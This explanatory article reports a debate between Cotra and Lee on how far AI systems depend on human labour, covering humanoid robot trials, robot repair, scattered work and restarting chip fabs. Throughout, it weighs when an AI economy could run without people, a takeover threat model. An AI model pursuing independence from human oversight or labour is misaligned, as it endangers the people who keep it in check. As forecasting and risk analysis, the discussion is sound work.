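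Most humanoid robots in factories are still on trial. In one of the longest trials, at BMW's plant in South Carolina, Figure 02 robots from the American company Figure loaded metal parts into a welding machine. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives the total running time as more than 1,250 hours, about seven months of full-time work for one person. heise's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* reports that the robots loaded over 90,000 parts, or about 72 an hour. The targets were to place more than 99% of parts correctly in each shift and to need no human help, but Figure did not share data on how well the robots met them, according to Assembly Magazine. BMW was satisfied enough to continue, and announced in 2026 that the next model would work in parts logistics.

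Results from independent tests are worse. *Introducing PhAIL* describes a test in which four VLA models controlled the same robot arm and moved objects from one bin to another. Each model did hundreds of runs, and the operator did not know which one was in control. In April 2026 the best model worked at about 5% of a person's speed and needed help about every four minutes. If each rescue took 30 seconds, one person could look after eight arms, but together the arms would do only 40% of what that person could do by hand. The models were openly available, and companies may have better ones.

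### A month between breakdowns

Lee considers repair as important as skill. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. Nobody will buy a robot, however skilled, if an elbow motor wears out every week and the robot has to go back to the factory.

Musk's account of Optimus supports him. One problem Musk listed in October 2026 was making sure the robot does not wear out after a month of use. Tesla has installed most of a production line designed for a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. The line could keep only about 87,000 robots at work if each lasted a month, but about ten million if each lasted ten years. In practice a worn robot might need only a new hand, so the difference would be smaller.

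Musk's predicted dates deserve less trust than his list of faults. Electrek reports that in January 2025 he promised 10,000 Optimus robots that year, and a year later admitted that none were doing useful work. He now expects to deliver the first robots to other companies around the end of 2027. The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported that production had risen roughly tenfold in recent months, but Tesla was struggling to make the robots reliably. 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, notes that Tesla's third-quarter results gave no figures for Optimus output, orders or sales.

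Frequent breakdowns would matter less if robots could repair one another. If a robot works for 100 hours and then takes another robot ten hours to mend, repairs take up about a tenth of the fleet's labour, which a machine economy could sustain. Lee similarly concedes that an AI population that needed only a thousand bodies could get by with robots that broke down every week. But repairing a robot takes dexterous hands and a supply of spare parts, and Optimus has about 10,000 parts.

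### Someone at a mine in Chile

Some factories already run for long periods with hardly anyone inside. Since 2001, robots at the Japanese company Fanuc have built other robots unattended for up to 30 days at a time. About a decade later, a Philips plant in the Netherlands was making electric razors with 128 robots and nine people, who checked quality. But each of these factories makes only a narrow range of products.

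Lee expects this pattern to last. For most factory jobs, a simple robot bolted to the floor can do 90% of the work more cheaply than a humanoid, if a person brings it the parts. Much of the remaining human work is scattered, such as climbing telephone poles to replace cables and crawling under buildings to connect them. Even if machines can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, a person has to be there to do the rest.

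Cotra asked whether a few thousand people might be enough to support millions of robots before machines became fully self-sufficient. Lee thought it would take tens of millions, even in a society where an AI made every decision and directed people through cameras and earpieces. He later said he did not know whether the number was millions or hundreds of millions. They agree about the present, in which Cotra guesses that AI systems depend on tens of millions of people.

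Work takes more people when it is scattered, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an AI economy needs the labour of ten million people and robots do 99% of it. The rest amounts to 100,000 full-time jobs. But if that work is spread over 200,000 sites that each need someone on hand day and night, it takes about 840,000 people working 40 hours a week.

Remote control could bring the number down again. If the robots at the mine had good enough hands but poor judgement, a person on another continent could briefly take over when a task was difficult, then help at another site. Lee's argument about scattered tasks therefore depends on his argument about bodies. Neither he nor Cotra has a detailed count of the jobs that would remain, and Cotra would like someone to make one.

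### If every chip worker vanished

Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough. He imagines that every employee in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain, and he thinks the rest of humanity could quite possibly take decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific things, such as the settings that stop a particular machine from developing a particular fault. He expects similar problems throughout the economy. He allows that an AI system that had taken over the routine work might already hold this knowledge, but he questions how much of it the system would have.

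Cotra gives two answers. First, developers will have trained AI systems on the Taiwanese workers' jobs, because automating those jobs is profitable. Second, AI systems may become good enough at learning in general not to need such training. They would search the textbooks for help with an unfamiliar task, do it badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee questioned whether automating chip fabs would be profitable. A fab would save its workers' wages, but it might not produce many more chips, and he assumes that machines already do most of the routine work. Cotra and Collier replied that the profit would come from building more fabs. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, and a shortage of trained people holds up new fabs abroad. Lee accepted that companies will try to automate fabs. TSMC's trouble finding skilled staff in Arizona suggests that they have an incentive to do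 so.

Collier pointed out that the argument is weaker for the thousands of firms that supply the chip industry. Few developers will train a model specially to make one kind of valve. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover such jobs, much as language models learned to write code, write essays and answer history questions from the same broad training. Robots in 2026 are far from being able to do this, though language models were once just as far from writing useful programs.

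Some historical evidence supports her second answer. The makers of Fogbank found an impurity that nobody had recorded, and Rapidus made working 2 nm transistors within four years of its founding. But both could hire experienced people and buy from suppliers who knew their trades. In Lee's scenario, the people who design and build the chipmaking machines are gone too. Decades seems too long an estimate for restarting production of older chips, but it is plausible for the newest.

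The scenario is also harsher than what a self-sufficient AI would face. Companies would normally automate a fab while its workers were still there to correct mistakes, so the machines would have been doing the job for a while before the workers were gone. The AI systems also wouldn't need new chips straight away. If a tenth of their working chips failed each year, 35% would still work after ten years and 12% after 20. The systems could survive a ten-year restart, though in much smaller numbers. They would have far less time to learn how to run the power grid, because a gas-fired station needs fuel every day.

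### What would change their minds?

At the end of the interview, Cotra and Lee name the signs they would look for over the next two or three years. Cotra would watch how quickly robot hands improve and how many humanoids manufacturers make. She expects general-purpose robots to get noticeably better, and would push her predicted dates back if they stagnated. Above all, she would look for machines taking over more of the work of producing AI, from power stations to fabs, whether or not they look human. She would track how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems.

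These signs concern only robots. Cotra thinks superintelligent systems might instead become self-sufficient by developing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard to be confident that the probability of this is very low. Lee does not rule it out, but thinks it could take decades.

Lee considers humanoid robots the most important sign, and would watch their number, abilities, cost and ease of repair. If their number rose rapidly, he would suspect he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good, because people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs to suit clumsy hands. If robotics advanced quickly but manufacturers made few humanoids, he would conclude that people were still doing something essential.

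Worldwide shipments of humanoid robots nearly quadrupled in a year, which is evidence against his view. TechNode also reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments, up from about half. But those categories include robots on trial, and the evidence on cost and repair still supports him. When Tesla delivers Optimus to other companies, they will be able to measure how long it works between repairs.
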